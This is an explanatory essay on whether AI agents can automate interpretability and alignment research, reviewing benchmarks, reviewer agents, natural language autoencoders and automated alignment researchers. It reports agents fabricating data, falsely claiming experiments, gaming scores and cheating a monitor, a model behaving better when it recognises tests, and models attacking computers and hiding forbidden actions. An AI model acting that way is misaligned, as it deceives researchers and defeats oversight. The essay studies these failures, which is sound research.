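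Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed routine. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, but ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In four, it inferred the answer from example inputs and outputs without ever loading the model. Scoring only the conclusions would miss these gaps in testing.

Success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones. On a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers, HyVE described eight of ten components correctly with Claude but only one with Gemini, which had done best at identifying tasks on the artificial circuits. Gemini often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it.

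Agents make similar mistakes with SAE features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or cats, and had them search 131,072 features for the one that best represents each. The agents wrote their own test texts and could measure any feature's activation on them. The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating the concept from similar material, close to the 98.9 for features that experts picked. But when the researchers amplified the features to push the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8.

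The set-up partly explains this gap. The agents could measure activations but had no tool for amplifying a feature before they submitted it, and some of the experts' features came from a public list of features known to work for steering. The agents also misread their own data, which is more worrying. Claude Opus 5 sensibly rejected a "cat" feature after finding that it also activated on "copycat" and "catalytic converter". But for Portuguese, it submitted a feature that activated more strongly on its own English test sentence than on the Portuguese one.

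### When more rounds help

The agent in the Pitfalls study gained little from running its own experiments, but other agents have gained more. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents that tested and revised their explanations predicted activations 7.7 percent more accurately than existing methods on hard-to-interpret SAE features. One of those features, which had puzzled the researchers, turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. Khan and colleagues found that removing HyVE's testing loop lowered its success at identifying tasks by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

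A third positive result is weaker than it looks. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) found that a revised explanation beat the original for 64 to 83 percent of features. But each original was compared with up to four revisions, and with four equally good revisions, one of them would beat an equally good original 80 percent of the time by chance. The comparison also used the same measures that guided the revisions and picked the winner.

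Differences in the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Multi-shot AutoInterp tested difficult features, where a first guess is more likely to be wrong. The one-pass baseline in the Pitfalls study already had results from every tool, including causal tests, so the agent had less to add. The answers in the Pitfalls study were also easier to guess or remember.

The scoring may hide improvements too. The agent in *automating interpretability with agents 2* only matched Delphi. It once spent 45 attempts rewording an explanation to gain 2 percent, without running any more experiments. It rarely tested what a feature does to the model's output, because explaining that better didn't raise its score. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. More rounds seem to help when they add evidence that the first pass lacked and using that evidence raises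 the score.

### Who checks the agents?

Researchers who use agents every day report similar problems, but also some successes. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of work with an agent called Scribe in 2025. Given a model trained on DNA and a vague request to find interesting features, Scribe rediscovered one that Goodfire and its collaborators had included in a paper. Goodfire also found that agents propose good follow-up experiments, and that running several agents on the same question can be worthwhile.

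The agents' main weakness was optimism. When a bug or missing dataset blocked an experiment, they sometimes made up data showing the expected result. They described poor results as "meaningful signal" and treated a suspicious 100 percent accuracy as a breakthrough. An experiment's conclusion can't be checked with tests the way a program can. Goodfire had other AI models criticise the agents' work, which caught some errors, but human checking remained the main bottleneck.

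In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan also concluded that agents could already run the experiments and that the hard part was reviewing and trusting them. Some agents claimed to have switched off components to test their effects, but their code had not done so. A reviewer who read only the final report could not detect this.

Tan and his collaborators therefore built MechEvalAgent, which reads the report, inspects the code and reruns the experiments. It also checks whether the findings hold for new data or models. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90 percent had at least one reproducibility problem, though many of the problems were mundane, such as missing packages.

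Human reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. It agreed with the humans on more than 80 percent of checks, while versions that couldn't run code agreed on only about 45 percent. The human reviews are a fairly weak standard, because the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one reviewed each project. The agent looks useful as a second reviewer, but Tan admits that nobody knows how to evaluate such a reviewer.

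### Searching for a hidden motive

In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that gives agents a more direct source of evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models as a pair. The verbalizer receives an activation, which is the set of numbers the subject model has computed at one point in a text, and describes it in words. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered activation similar to the original.

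This is the idea behind OpenAI's simulation score, except that the score now trains the explainer as well as grading it. The descriptions became more informative during training. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. But the score doesn't require readable English, and a private code would score just as well if the reconstructor could decode it. The commentary attributes the verbalizer's ordinary prose mostly to its initial training. Even a readable description could contain false details and still help the reconstructor.

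Anthropic also tested whether the tool helps agents find a hidden motive that researchers had planted in a model. Noqta reports that agents with natural language autoencoders usually failed, but they identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with under 3 percent for the baselines.

At that rate, a failed search provides little reassurance. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and the agent finds such motives 15 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the agent finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall only to about 46 percent.

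## Will interpretability be the first alignment agenda that AI can automate?

Some safety researchers expect AI to automate interpretability before other kinds of alignment research, even though today's agents have skipped experiments and invented results. They base this expectation more on the nature of the work than on the agents' current skill.

Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. An agent can run most of the experiments with only a model and some computing power, use the many tools that already exist, and check many claims with causal tests. Other supporters stress that the work is repetitive. AI could quickly run a huge number of small analyses, which together might reveal how a larger and more capable system reasons.

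### Does the work suit AI?

Interpretability research needs only a model and computing power, which is a real advantage over fields such as drug research. It has little advantage over other alignment research, though. Someone testing a new way to train a model not to lie also needs only a model and computing power.

The experiments also get harder as the questions get more realistic. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, long written reasoning and complex environments. Researchers outside the big labs usually can't look inside those labs' best models. As testingthewaters points out, these researchers don't know whether Goodfire's methods would work on models with unpublished architectures.

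Repetition sets interpretability apart more clearly, but mainly when the task is to describe a model's parts. It helps less with explaining how features work together. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and though most of these are probably unrelated, someone has to work out which ones matter. Repetition also doesn't help much with a one-off question, such as why a model lied in a particular conversation.

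The best argument that interpretability will be first is that a computer can check the results. For example, it can test the claim that removing a certain attention head will stop GPT-2 Small from answering "Mary". Checking results is much harder in research on corrigibility, which is about getting AI systems to accept correction from people. Much of the difficulty there is in defining success precisely, and an agent has no score to improve until someone does.

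But such a test only checks a prediction, and several explanations can lead to the same prediction. It can also understate a component's importance, because when researchers remove one component, others may make up for the loss. Google DeepMind lists this effect, called self-repair, among the obstacles to fully understanding a network. People also don't always agree on what to check. Tan notes that when human reviewers ask whether a finding generalises, some may mean whether the method works on other tasks, and others whether the insight holds for other models.

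### Grading methods by their usefulness

In a more careful version of the argument, an agent invents an interpretability method, and researchers grade the method by how much it helps with other tasks instead of grading explanations directly. They choose tasks whose answers are hard to predict from the model's behaviour alone but can be verified automatically.

Suppose the task is to predict which of 1,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, will work on a given model. One AI system predicts with the new method and a copy predicts without it. Running the jailbreaks shows which predictions were right. The method scores higher the more it improves accuracy and the less computation it uses. To stop the agent from inventing a trick that works on only one task, researchers hide some tasks from it and count only the scores on those.

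This kind of automation could work even if nobody agrees on what an explanation should look like, but it only covers problems with well-specified goals. If the task is to find situations in which a model would behave badly, another AI model may have to judge what counts as bad, and an agent trained hard against that judge will learn to exploit its mistakes. A method developed on short tasks may also reveal nothing about a model that pursues a goal over a much longer period. So even supporters concede that this automation may apply to only part of safety research.

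Google DeepMind wants human researchers to use similar tests, which it calls proxy tasks. Its examples include finding a hidden goal trained into a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It warns that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model openly admits to lying could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Anthropic's search for planted motives was a proxy task, and the agents usually failed it.

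### A rival that may already be ahead

The main rival to interpretability as the first alignment agenda AI can automate is training models out of bad behaviour that benchmarks already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do this for ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The researchers worked through Anthropic's fellowship programme and chose this kind of research for reasons much like Tan's: progress is limited by human time, and benchmarks already exist that can be used to determine whether a fix works.

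For each problem, four agents surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate system scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the five copies shared their results and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

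The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing the behaviour on only some of the tests.

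Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. But the results didn't generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, which counts against trying to automate interpretability with a single score, such as detection accuracy.

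### How the agents compared with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

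Anthropic's most striking comparison is for deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. But the human figure averages six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure comes from their best methods. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed well over half the gap.

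The agents also had many more tries than the humans. Their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and some of those would have scored well partly by luck. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either scored zero or failed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A researcher who had seen their idea fail might have fixed it in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues reasonably say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can find promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and that people can then refine them.

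That check on general abilities was fairly weak. The trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The monitoring system also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

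In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The scores came from automated audits, which may miss problems that appear in real use. An earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives some reason to worry about this. In it, agents looked for ways to use weak models to supervise stronger ones. According to The Decoder, the agents beat human researchers, but the gains vanished in production.

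Still, if automating an agenda means having AI do everything from proposing an idea to testing it, this kind of training is a stronger candidate for first than interpretability. AI began describing neurons earlier, but that was only one part of interpretability research. For the training work, people still chose the ten problems and checked the benchmarks, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each.

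### Do the agents need human ideas?

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference, which suggests that agents can already choose a research direction without expert help, at least where good methods exist. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same published technique. When the researchers removed the initial survey of published work, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent, although that comparison used only one run of each kind. Agents may do worse on an interpretability question that has no established method to improve.

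### How much is there to automate?

Agents will be able to do more interpretability research if networks are simple inside. Many researchers have doubted that they are because of superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If these researchers are right, an agent can't learn much by studying neurons directly. It first needs something like a sparse autoencoder, whose errors will affect the agent's explanations.

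Cammarata helped find the early evidence for superposition, but in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread it. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, says he now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share.

He argues that many other neurons look polysemantic because they started with one concept and spread to related ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

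Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence, with an improved architecture. He judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the new model's last layer easy to interpret, whereas he had found almost no interpretable ones in that layer of the original. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of these sides have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

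He warns against taking these percentages too literally, since they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. His tools can also mislead. A neuron for the Titanic appeared to have several unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

If Cammarata is right, agents can skip the sparse autoencoder and study the network itself, testing explanations with what he calls experiments "at agentic scale". That would also partly answer the question of which units to interpret, which Atkinson and Feucht considered part of the hard, conceptual work.

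*Media Monitor* reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, which concedes part of Potts's point. Cammarata's figures and Hilton's may be compatible because they measure different things. A researcher could identify the main function of 90 percent of a model's neurons and still have almost no idea how they work together when the model writes a program or deceives someone. Most of the work would then remain, and better descriptions of the neurons would complete only a little of it. But starting from neurons with clear functions would make the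 rest easier, so Potts seems too dismissive if the evidence holds up.

### The target has moved

During this debate, two leading interpretability teams moved away from trying to understand whole networks. Google DeepMind's team said in December 2025 that this goal still seemed far out of reach and that progress had been disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. It later thought it would have learned much more by testing whether the autoencoders helped with practical tasks.

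They said that reverse-engineering networks was one bet among several, not that everyone should stop trying it. Cammarata's essay challenges some of their reasons, because they listed superposition and the errors of sparse autoencoders among the main obstacles. But even if every neuron were easy to describe, self-repair would still make causal tests hard to interpret, and models would still spread their work over many steps and interactions with outside tools.

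Their favourite example of useful work came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its activations linked to this awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They found the pattern by comparing the model's activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers didn't have to label a million features or explain how the rest of the model worked.

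Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think.

One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to look at its activations. Another reason is that AI models have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time, or what in their situation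 led them to act that way.

This shift makes it more important to decide what is worth explaining, because the plan is no longer to explain everything. Someone has to choose which incident to investigate and what would count as finding its cause. Agents can help with the experiments, and Google DeepMind's team already lists some investigations carried out by agents among the field's successes. But investigating a single incident involves less of the repetitive work that made interpretability look so easy to automate.

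Checking explanations also matters more. If investigators misunderstand why a model attacked a real system, the developer may fix the wrong problem and release the model again. Investigators have no published answer to compare their explanation with, and an experiment that recreates the incident may leave out whatever caused it. The model that writes or checks the explanation may also be untrustworthy.
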